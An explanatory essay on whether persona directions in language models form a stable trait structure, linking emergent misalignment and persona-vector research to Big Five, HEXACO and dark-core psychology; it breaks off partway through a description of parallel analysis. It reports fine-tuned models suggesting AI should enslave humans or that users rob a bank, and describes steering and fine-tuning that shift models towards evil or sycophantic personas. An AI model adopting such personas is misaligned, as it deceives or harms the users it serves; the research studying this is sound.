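# Do persona features in language models have a stable trait structure?

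## Persona features and the question of trait structure

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. To predict well, it has to imitate many kinds of writers and speakers, and it keeps this ability after further training as a chat assistant. The same model can answer as a patient teacher, a flatterer or a villain, depending on the preceding text. Researchers have found patterns in the models' internal numbers that correspond to these differences in character. Strengthening the pattern for sycophancy, for instance, makes a model flatter its user. Psychologists have long argued that the thousands of words for human character reduce to a few dimensions, most famously the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). It is not yet clear whether the patterns in language models also reduce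 to a few dimensions, or whether those dimensions are the same across models.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the interest in persona features began with an accidental finding. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) recount in *Where is the Mind?* that Jan Betley was fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code for an unrelated experiment. He happened to ask the model about its alignment, and it answered that it was misaligned.

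Betley and colleagues then studied the effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

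In two control experiments reviewed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as having an educational purpose. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The educational framing changes what the code implies about its author, so one possible explanation is that fine-tuning shifts which character the model plays. Insecure code is not necessary for the effect either. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that researchers trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank.

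### Activations, directions and fine-tuning

Testing that explanation requires looking inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running total is the residual stream, and the list at one layer for one token is an activation. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that many of these studies use, an activation has 3,584 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 3,584-dimensional space. The attention heads in each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation late in a conversation can reflect who has been speaking and how.

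Interpretability researchers assume that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. Under this assumption, the projection of an activation h onto a direction v, h·v/|v|, measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In 3,584 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may come from an uninteresting property that both directions share, such as the length of the answers used to compute them.

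Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and looks at how the answers change. Projection can show only that the direction is correlated with the behaviour. Steering is a crude tool, however, and OpenAI reports that answers steered strongly enough to become misaligned were sometimes incoherent or broke off.

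Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. One common method saves compute by freezing the original weight matrix W and training only a small correction, called a LoRA adapter. The correction is the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. Beckmann and Butlin point out that such an adapter can learn to add one constant vector b to the residual stream at every token. If b equals αv, fine-tuning does exactly what steering does. This shows how training on a narrow dataset could change a model's character in every context, although it doesn't show that real fine-tuning works this way.

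Researchers can also look for directions without naming a trait first, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. They found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o this way, and it is more active in misaligned versions of the model. Here, "persona feature" means a dictionary feature like this one, "persona vector" means a direction found by contrasting two sets of answers, and "persona direction" means either.

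### How to extract a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the contrast method, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises. The method needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description. A language model uses these to write pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) and questions whose answers can reveal the trait.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, applied the recipe to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they asked the model 40 questions under each of ten prompts (five opposing pairs), which produced 400 answers. For empathy, one prompt asked for deep understanding and compassion, and its counterpart asked for detachment and a focus on facts. One question described a friend who had just lost a job. A separate judge model then scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers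 kept answers to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the negative prompts that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026), which credits its filter to Chen and colleagues, also required a coherence score of at least 50. Filtering removes answers in which the model ignored its instructions, for example by declining to play a villain.

The remaining steps are arithmetic. The researchers average the activations over all tokens of an answer, then over all the answers in each group, and subtract:

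v = mean(expressed) − mean(suppressed)

The formula in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) has one index for the trait and another for the layer, so each trait has one vector per layer. The researcher must choose among these vectors and usually picks one from a layer near the middle.

Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction largely cancels the subject matter, but any other difference between the groups remains. If evil answers are also ruder or shorter than harmless ones, the vector will point partly towards rudeness or brevity. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, give this warning about a misalignment direction they built in much the same way. The vector also depends on what the researcher contrasts the trait with. A vector from "cold" to "empathetic" may not match one from "neutral" to "empathetic",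 even if two papers give them the same label.

The method fails when a model won't produce answers for one of the two groups. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits on two open models, and one of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil answers when its system prompt contained the word "evil". This left the "expressed" group empty, so they could not compute its mean. Yet a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model worked when they added it to the original, so the direction existed even though the standard method could not find it. Mapping a safety-trained model's traits with this method alone therefore risks missing some of the most harmful ones.

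Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up) in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and did smaller experiments with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Steering with a vector produced the matching behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on datasets that induce bad traits, some by design and some as a side effect. Changes in a trait after fine-tuning, intended or not, correlated strongly with shifts in the model's activations along that trait's vector. They could also predict much of the change before training by measuring how much further along the vector the dataset's answers lay than the answers the model would have given.

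### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, a post by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the fullest statement of the idea that training selects a character. During pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and machines from science fiction. Post-training, which produces a chat assistant, refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code no longer implies malice, and in experiments the model does not become broadly misaligned.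 The account also implies that fine-tuning should reuse persona directions from pretraining. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether a model might have goals that belong to no character.

In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one critic objected that the theory explains results only after the fact. The critic argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory could also have explained the result if the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training examples don't look like carelessness, because the security holes appear for no apparent reason. He also cited a cleaner case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The critic granted that this case was harder to explain away.

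In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, models gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the data (the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset). Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. Their result is evidence against a complete switch, but it is weaker evidence against the version of Marks and colleagues, in which training makes some traits more probable, because that shift could well be stronger on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

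### Four claims and three rival answers

Chen and colleagues found that training models on a dataset of wrong answers to mathematics problems made them more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. The training may have changed three separate traits, or a single property that each of three vectors partly measures. Chen and colleagues left this question open, asking how many dimensions the space of personas has and whether it has a natural set of axes.

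To say that persona directions have a stable trait structure is to make at least four claims, and each can hold without the others.

1. A few dimensions suffice. Given vectors for hundreds of traits or roles, a handful of directions reproduces most of the differences among them.
2. The dimensions are interpretable. A direction can summarise a lot of variation and still have no clear meaning. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, could readily interpret the main dimension among the roles that they had models play, but found the later ones harder to put into words.
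3. They recur across models, layers and fine-tunes.
4. Changing them changes behaviour. A tidy map of traits might be something a researcher can read off the activations while the model makes no use of it.

How much persona features recur depends on what is being compared. Haseeb and Tahir trained three LoRA adapters for one small Qwen model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each adapter they ranked the attention heads by how much they pushed activations towards misalignment, and the same three heads appeared in the top five each time. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. The test used only nine prompts, but it is good evidence that related fine-tunes of one model share internal mechanisms.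 Li and colleagues found that this sharing has limits. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Comparing different models is harder because their activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, which makes a cosine between them meaningless, so one has to compare the relations among traits instead.

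There are three possible structures to test against the evidence. The simplest is a single broad dimension, which might run from good to bad, or from near the default assistant to far from it, as in the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues. These two versions are easy to confuse because a villain is both bad and unlike the assistant, but a bard or a hermit is unlike the assistant without being bad. If this answer is right, the wrong mathematics answers moved the models along one line, and "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" are three imperfect measures of their position on it.

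Another answer is that models have several distinct traits, as the Big Five is said to describe for people. If so, some training should raise sycophancy without changing malice, and the traits should still differ after whatever they all share is removed.

The trait structure of persona features may come only from the words and prompts used to extract them. Language enters at every step of the extraction, from the description of the trait to the judge's verdict. A model trained on a lot of writing about people will place "kind" near "warm" because writers do, whether or not the two traits go together in the model's own behaviour. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, extracted directions for 385 pairs of opposite traits from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The relations among these directions correlated at 0.77 with the relations among the same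 traits in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, which they take as a sign that the structure is latent in language. They also caution that a matching geometry does not establish that the model uses it. Their prompts named well-known characters as examples of each trait. Without the names, the correlation fell from 0.775 to 0.635 on the 220 traits where they could compare the methods, so the wording of the prompts accounts for some of the match but not most of it.

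The form of the training data can matter more than its subject. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.80 between the misalignment directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences. The two subjects have little in common, but both datasets consist of ordinary chat. When they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original medical direction. Personality psychologists have debated a similar question about people for decades, since much of their data also consists of words about character.

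## The Big Five, HEXACO and dark traits in people

The Big Five grew out of the study of dictionary words for character. In 1884 the English scientist Francis Galton used a dictionary to estimate how many such words English has. He assumed that the differences between people that matter most in their dealings with one another will become single words in some or all of the world's languages. Psychologists now call this the lexical hypothesis, and Lewis Goldberg's *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993) traces the Big Five back to it. If the hypothesis is true, a dictionary contains a fairly complete list of the important traits, and that list doesn't depend on any psychologist's theory.

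### From 18,000 words to five factors

Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert made the first thorough list of English personality words in 1936. They searched an unabridged dictionary for every term that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's and found almost 18,000, according to *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008). About 4,500 named stable traits, such as "sociable" or "aggressive". The rest named passing moods, physical features and talents, or judgements of a person's worth, such as "excellent" and "irritating". Most later researchers kept only the trait words. "Evil", one of the traits that Chen and colleagues extracted from language models, is close to a pure judgement of worth, so some later word lists would probably have left it out.

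People then rate themselves, or someone they know, on each adjective, and researchers compute how strongly each pair of adjectives correlates across people. They use factor analysis, a statistical method explained in the next section, to look for a few unobserved variables that could account for those correlations. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves assertive and energetic, one factor can represent all three words.

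Nobody in the 1940s could factor-analyse thousands of words, so Raymond Cattell reduced the 4,500 trait words to 35 variables and concluded that these contained twelve factors. Other researchers reanalysed his data and could not reproduce the twelve. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force, compared eight samples in 1961 and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". John Digman had argued for at least ten factors, but changed his mind in 1978 while preparing some of the classic data for a statistics class. He found clerical errors in two of Cattell's tables and noticed that the studies agreed closely when he extracted five factors from each, but not when he extracted six or more.

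These studies all relied on Cattell's variables, so their agreement was less impressive than it looked. Warren Norman suspected that a fuller vocabulary would reveal more dimensions. Goldberg tested this by having people rate themselves on 1,710 trait adjectives. He grouped the adjectives into Norman's 75 categories of meaning, then ran a factor analysis. The first five factors were the familiar ones, and they hardly changed when he extracted more. In another study, of 475 very common adjectives, self-ratings and peer ratings gave nearly the same result.

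Extraversion contrasts talkative, assertive people with silent, reserved ones. Agreeableness runs from kindness and trust to hostility and selfishness, and conscientiousness from thoroughness to carelessness. Neuroticism covers nervousness and moodiness, though many researchers score it in reverse as emotional stability. Openness, which lexical researchers often call intellect, includes imagination and curiosity. Each factor summarises many narrower traits, and Goldberg chose the name "Big Five" to convey that breadth.

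In 1992 Goldberg published 100 adjectives that serve as markers of the five factors. UBC Sauder's *Trait Descriptive Adjectives (TDA)* gives "kind" as an example for agreeableness and "systematic" for conscientiousness. Goldberg kept only adjectives that clearly belonged to one factor and left out those that blur the boundaries between factors. The list is therefore an efficient way to score people on the Big Five, but factoring ratings of its words is a poor way to find out whether there are five factors. This is true of ratings from both people and language models.

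### Do the factors describe people or words?

Goldberg and Dean Peabody used one representative set of trait scales to compare people's ratings of themselves or others with judgements of how the traits relate in meaning, which didn't describe anyone in particular. The two structures were similar, but the ratings had five dimensions and the judgements of meaning had six.

The similarity may exist because kind people usually are warm, and speakers have learned from this that "kind" is close to "warm". Or raters who know that someone is kind may mark them as warm without having seen any warmth. Agreement between self-ratings and peer ratings does not show which explanation is right, because both sets of raters share a language. Records of behavior would be a better test. The same ambiguity affects persona vectors. Geng and colleagues found that the geometry of these vectors resembles human ratings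 of fictional characters.

Peabody also drew attention to how strongly trait words convey approval or disapproval. He built sets of four words, such as "generous", "thrifty", "extravagant" and "stingy". Generous and extravagant people both spend freely, but only "generous" is a compliment. By separating description from evaluation, he arrived at three dimensions: general evaluation, assertiveness, and impulse control versus expressiveness. Goldberg at first preferred this model to the Big Five, but he gave it up because any reasonably representative pool of common adjectives kept producing five factors. He still acknowledged that all of them except extraversion are strongly related to evaluation.

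### Honesty-humility and the six-factor model

When researchers repeated the procedure in more languages, the fifth factor sometimes did not appear. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) describe Hungarian and Italian studies in which agreeableness split in two and none of the first five factors looked like intellect. Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *A Six-Factor Structure of Personality-Descriptive Adjectives*, compared six-factor solutions from Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish and found a similar set of six in each. The resulting model is HEXACO, which stands for honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience.

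Honesty-humility contrasts sincere, fair and modest people with sly, greedy and pretentious ones. HEXACO also defines two of the Big Five factors differently. Ashton and colleagues describe an agreeableness factor that runs from gentleness and patience to anger and ill temper, whereas in the Big Five a hot temper is mainly a sign of neuroticism.

| Trait | Usual place in the Big Five | Place in HEXACO |
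| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot temper | High neuroticism | Low agreeableness |
| Anxiety | High neuroticism | High emotionality |
| Sentimentality | High agreeableness | High emotionality |
| Sincerity and modesty | High agreeableness, if the questionnaire includes them | High honesty-humility |

HEXACO separates two forms of cooperation. People high in honesty-humility don't exploit others even when they could get away with it, while people high in HEXACO agreeableness tolerate others who exploit them. People who score high on honesty-humility also cheat less, and they give away more in the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money with another. A sycophantic answer from an AI assistant is both accommodating and insincere, so a Big Five questionnaire with no items on sincerity could score a sycophantic assistant as simply agreeable.

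Some defenders of the Big Five reply that honesty-humility is only a part of agreeableness. The widely used NEO questionnaires, by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, place straightforwardness and modesty there. HEXACO's developers answer that this groups together traits that behave differently. For instance, married people tend to assume that their spouse resembles them in straightforwardness and modesty, but much less so in compliance, which the NEO also counts as part of agreeableness. Other critics suspect that honesty-humility is a "bloated specific", a narrow factor that appears only because a word list contains many near-synonyms. If so, its defining words should have unusually high loadings, but their loadings are not unusually high.

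John and colleagues were more cautious, treating honesty-humility as a possible addition to the Big Five and therefore as further support for the original factors. They also noted that factors beyond the fifth rarely recur in studies by independent teams. But adopting HEXACO also means moving anger out of neuroticism and sentimentality out of agreeableness, so "addition" understates the change.

### Why researchers find three, five or six

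Five or six factors may be too many for a universal model. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only Three Factors of Personality Description Are Fully Replicable Across Languages*, compared 14 sets of trait words from 12 languages. They extracted solutions with one to six factors from each set and compared all 91 pairs of sets. For each pair, they rotated one structure to match the other as closely as possible and measured the resulting agreement with congruence coefficients, a kind of cosine between lists of loadings. On average, three was the largest number of factors that recurred across languages. The rotation aligned the axes within each pair, so differently placed axes are unlikely to explain why the larger solutions failed to recur.

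Ashton and Lee disputed how the team had interpreted its coefficients and which studies it had included. In *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010), the team stood by its conclusion. In *Towards a Pan-cultural Personality Structure* (2014), De Raad, Barelds and colleagues then merged 11 datasets, covering 7,104 people and 1,993 trait terms, by translating the terms into English. They found three core components, which they named dynamism, affiliation and order. These roughly match extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

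Much of the disagreement comes from which trait words researchers choose to analyse. Peabody and Goldberg considered this choice by far the most important influence on any factor structure, and Goldberg adds that a larger sample cannot counteract it. Dutch researchers left out words for intellect and talent but included extremely negative ones, such as "sadistic" and "criminal", and their fifth factor emphasised unconventionality and rebelliousness. German researchers included words for intellect and found a clear intellect factor. In English, the fifth factor was called "culture" for years because Tupes and Christal had almost no intellect variables to analyse. Cattell had replaced his intellect variables with an intelligence test and later dropped the test.

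The results also depend on how many factors a researcher keeps. In the Hungarian data, intellect was missing from the five-factor solution but appeared when the researchers extracted six. According to Saucier's *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (2009), many studies that confirmed the Big Five also yield the six-factor alternative if the analyst extracts one more factor, so supporters of both models can cite the same dataset. Two Italian teams found different factors even though they began with the same vocabulary.

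Researchers can agree on a space of traits and still disagree about its axes. Goldberg compares the problem to mapping the Earth, where any set of perpendicular axes would locate cities equally precisely and cartographers had to choose one by convention. For example, the NEO questionnaires score warmth under extraversion, while the lexical model puts it under agreeableness. Two language models could likewise share a space of persona directions even if their leading components have different names, so it makes sense to compare the spaces before the individual axes.

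Translating a questionnaire and confirming its expected structure is a lenient test, according to Saucier and colleagues (2005), because any of several structures might pass. Lexical studies are stricter because they start from each language's own words. Giving a language model a Big Five questionnaire is closer to the lenient test.

### Dark traits and their common core

Researchers who study antisocial behaviour have usually started with particular vices. The best-known set is the dark triad of Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism (a sense of superiority and a need for attention) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Paulhus and Klaiber (2020) recall that attempts to place dark traits within the Big Five were messy. Narcissism, for example, combines low agreeableness with extraversion. Dark traits fit HEXACO more easily. In *Psychopathy, Machiavellianism, and Narcissism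 in the Five-Factor Model and the HEXACO model*, Lee and Ashton (2005) compared the triad with both models in 164 people and found that all three traits correlated with low honesty-humility.

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018), in *The dark core of personality*, looked for a common core in nine dark traits. They added egoism, moral disengagement, psychological entitlement, sadism, self-interest and spitefulness to the dark triad. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* describes moral disengagement as a style of thinking that lets people behave unethically without feeling distress. Moshagen and colleagues proposed that all nine traits express a single disposition, D, which is the tendency to pursue one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or maliciously provoking harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. D appears differently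 in different traits. A psychopathic person may hardly notice the harm, a Machiavellian one may notice it and not care, and a sadist may enjoy it.

To test the idea, they used a bifactor model, in which each questionnaire answer depends on both a general factor and a factor specific to one trait:

answer = a·D + b·(specific trait) + error

The weights a and b differ from item to item. In principle, the specific factors alone, D alone, or both together could explain the answers. Four studies with more than 2,500 people supported a strong general factor. D predicted many kinds of questionable conduct, including choices with real consequences for the participants. It also did not depend on any particular trait in the set, so D is unlikely to be just psychopathy or egoism under another name.

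Critics suggest that D, the dark core, could still be low honesty-humility under another name. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) describe a dispute between those who think the overlap among the dark triad traits is little more than low honesty-humility and those who think a dark core goes beyond its individual components. Someone who pays to hurt a rival out of spite is not obviously greedy or pretentious, but counts as high in D. The definition of D also includes beliefs that justify such behavior, which low honesty-humility does not require. Critics could instead equate D with low agreeableness, but Horsten's (2023) dissertation on the dark core includes a paper arguing that the two are functionally different. The statistical overlap between D and low honesty-humility is large enough that evidence for one is usually evidence for the other.

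D is the closest human counterpart to a single dimension behind many kinds of misconduct in language models, but the parallel is imperfect. A model gains nothing obvious from giving harmful medical advice. Training on wrong mathematics answers also increased hallucination, and people can make things up without malice. If one dimension does lie behind all these changes, it may be broader than D. Fitting a bifactor model is one way to test for such a dimension.

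### The general factor of personality

Some psychologists propose a single broad dimension above all other personality traits. Scores on the Big Five correlate with one another, although in theory they should not. In 2007 Janek Musek analysed several questionnaires in three samples and found a very strong first factor, which he named the general factor of personality, or the Big One. Musek (2024) describes people who score high on it as emotionally stable, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and open. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that he also suggested a physiological basis for the factor in the brain's serotonin and dopamine systems.

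The high end also makes a good impression. Bäckström, Björklund and Larsson (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, examined three questionnaires and attributed almost all of the variance that the five factors shared to one general factor related to social desirability. They then reworded a questionnaire to make its items less flattering or damning. For example, "I do sloppy work" might become "I leave small details unchecked". The reworded questionnaire kept the same five-factor structure.

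In a later experiment, Bäckström and Björklund found a robust general factor in a standard questionnaire but an unreliable one in a neutral version. The factor returned when they made the neutral items evaluative again. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with social desirability, because they manipulated the wording and observed its effect on the factor. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* (2020), they again found little support for higher-order factors in neutral questionnaires.

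Neutral wording could remove real content, since being reliable is both a trait and a virtue, so peer ratings are stronger evidence against a real general factor. In *Social desirability in personality inventories* (2014), Bäckström and Björklund found an evaluative factor in self-ratings and another in peer ratings, but the two did not correlate. If some people really were better all round, the people who know them should notice, and the two factors should correlate. Much of the general factor seems more likely to reflect how favourably each rater tends to answer.

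The same concern applies to the dark core, because its questionnaires ask about conduct that most people consider bad. It therefore matters that D also predicts what people do when their choices have real consequences. The problem may be worse with chat models, since developers train them to give answers that people approve of. Their questionnaire answers will probably show a first factor running from good to bad, even if their traits have little else in common.

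### Factors as descriptions and as causes

Even a factor that recurs in every language might only summarise correlations between traits rather than cause them. Jack Block objected in 1995 that factor-analysing lay descriptions of people does not produce a theory of personality. Denny Borsboom and other psychologists who favour network models object more specifically that traits can correlate because they influence one another, without any common cause. For example, someone who keeps tidy notes finds things faster, finishes work on time and so receives more responsibility. Tidiness, punctuality and dependability would then correlate, and factor analysis would return a conscientiousness factor, although nothing inside the person corresponds to it. The narrower traits within a factor also don't always behave as effects of one cause should. Those within extraversion, for instance, change differently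 as people age.

Costa and McCrae (1995), in *Solid ground in the wetlands of personality*, replied that Block had failed to recognise how useful a taxonomy of traits is, and that he had overlooked supporting evidence from outside lexical and questionnaire research. They are right that a taxonomy is useful, since psychologists can use the Big Five to organise findings and predict outcomes without knowing what causes the correlations. But this usefulness does not show that a person talks a lot because of a quantity called extraversion. Psychologists can't easily raise someone's extraversion directly and see whether talkativeness and assertiveness also increase. Steering a language model along a candidate factor comes close to such an experiment.

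### Differences between people and changes within one person

The Big Five describes how people differ from one another, and Peter Molenaar has argued that such a structure need not hold within any single person. Suppose that x is person i's score on a trait at time t. It can be split into the person's average m and a deviation d from that average:

x(i, t) = m(i) + d(i, t)

A study that measures many people on enough occasions shows how their average trait levels correlate, while a study that follows one person over time shows how that person's deviations from their own averages correlate. Neither set of correlations determines the other. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting pulse than people who don't, but anyone's pulse rises while they are exercising.

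The two kinds of structure match when a process is ergodic, a term Molenaar brought to psychology from thermodynamics (MATILDA, *Ergodicity in psychology*). Roughly, this requires that the same statistical model describe every person and not change over time. Few psychological processes are likely to meet both conditions, because people develop and differ in how they respond to events. *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009) therefore calls for researchers to analyse variation within individuals when they want conclusions about individuals.

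In *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (2024), Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that results about differences between people rarely transfer to processes within a person, or vice versa. They argue that a theory can still connect the two levels if researchers state it formally enough to derive the patterns it implies at each. A theory of anxiety, for example, could specify how worry and avoidance reinforce each other in one person and why some people end up more anxious than others. Researchers could then test the theory against both kinds of data.

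It is less clear what should count as a person in language models. A researcher can compare the default assistants of many models, have one model play hundreds of characters, or follow one assistant through a long conversation. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues describes how characters differ inside a model. The default assistants of different models may not differ along the same axis, and the traits that distinguish a villain from a teacher may not rise and fall together when one assistant changes.

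## How to test for trait structure in a language model

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each person and one column for each trait. For language models, the rows could be models, personas that one model plays, or fine-tunes of one model. Each choice can yield different factors, because traits vary together for different reasons in each population.

### What plays the part of the people

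The correlation between two traits, such as politeness and honesty, can depend on whether it is measured across models, across one model's personas, or across fine-tunes. Across models it might be positive, because developers who put more work into post-training might end up with models that are both more polite and more honest. Across the personas of a single model it could be negative, since the model can play charming con artists and blunt but honest friends. Across fine-tunes it depends on the training data. If many of the datasets reward flattery, politeness will rise as honesty falls, and a researcher who picked other datasets would find a different correlation.

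Pooling the populations does not help. When several models each play the same personas, the covariance of two traits is a sum:

total covariance = covariance between the models' averages + average covariance within models

If the first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.3, they cancel, and the pooled table shows no relation between politeness and honesty even though the two are related at each level. As Molenaar argued about people, the pattern at one level does not determine the pattern at the other.

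Running one model many times adds data but not independent subjects. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), each model answered 240 items 15 times. When the researchers averaged each model's 15 runs into a single row, they recovered almost the same factors, so noise between runs had not produced them. But averaging leaves 25 cases, and models from one developer probably resemble one another more than unrelated people do. The researchers also refitted the factors 17 times on reduced sets of models, and in four of these refits at least one factor changed noticeably.

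Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary slightly or a population from which each prompt samples a member. When they gave models a Big Five questionnaire with no persona, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher sampling temperatures, which make output more random. Persona prompts add the missing variance, but the researcher then decides how the traits vary together. If the prompts describe characters who are "kind and warm", kindness and warmth will correlate. Combining adjectives at random avoids this problem, and any correlation that remains shows how much asking for one trait also changes another.

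Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, instead used real people as the source of variation. They gave a model one Taiwanese student's answers to a questionnaire and asked it to answer six others as that student would, then repeated this for 272 students in all. Each row of data therefore contains the model's guesses about one student. This is a good test of what a model knows about how human traits go together, but it provides little evidence about the traits of the model's default assistant.

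Researchers who compare persona vectors can easily overlook the choice of population. The cosine between two vectors is a sum over the coordinates of the activation, so the observations behind a table of cosines from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct are 3,584 coordinates, not models or personas. The table shows how directions are arranged inside one model. Two traits can have nearly parallel vectors and still vary separately across fine-tunes.

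### Factors and principal components

The standard factor model describes each case's trait scores as

x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of standardised scores, f is a shorter list of unobserved factor scores, and Λ is the table of loadings that connects them. The last term, ε, is the part of each trait that no factor explains, including measurement error. If Ψ holds the correlations between the factors and Θ the variances of ε, the model implies that the correlations between traits are

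Σ = ΛΨΛᵀ + Θ

Θ is diagonal, so the factors must account for every correlation between traits but need not account for all of each trait's variance.

Principal component analysis (PCA) has no error term ε. It finds the direction along which the cases differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, call PCA a descriptive technique and factor analysis a measurement model, but note that the two often give similar results. The difference matters most for what a researcher may conclude, because a factor model makes predictions about the correlations that can be wrong, whereas principal components can be found in any table of numbers.

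Suppose that a researcher scores many personas on four traits. Two concern warmth and two concern diligence, with these correlations:

| | Kind | Warm | Careful | Orderly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Warm | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Careful | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Orderly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

A component's eigenvalue is the variance along it, and the eigenvalues of four standardised traits add up to 4. The first component weights all four traits equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation matrix, 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8. The second gives kind and warm the opposite sign from careful and orderly, so its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4. The other two separate the traits within each pair, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

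PC1 therefore explains 45% of the variance, and all four desirable traits load on it equally. This makes it look like a general factor of good character, even though the table contains two groups of traits. A single factor with equal loadings would predict the same correlation for every pair of traits. The best single value is the average, about 0.27, which is far too low for traits in the same group and too high for traits in different groups. Two factors reproduce the table exactly, with each trait loading 0.77 on its own factor and 0 on the other, and the factors correlating at 0.17. So a large first component in a study of personas is weak evidence for a single broad dimension until researchers check how well one factor predicts the individual correlations.

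### The number of factors and the choice of axes

An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since it explains more than a single trait does. The rule is too lenient, because chance correlations in a finite sample push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the traits are unrelated. John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to correct for this. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the common version:

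1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every trait keeps its own distribution of scores but loses its relation to the others.
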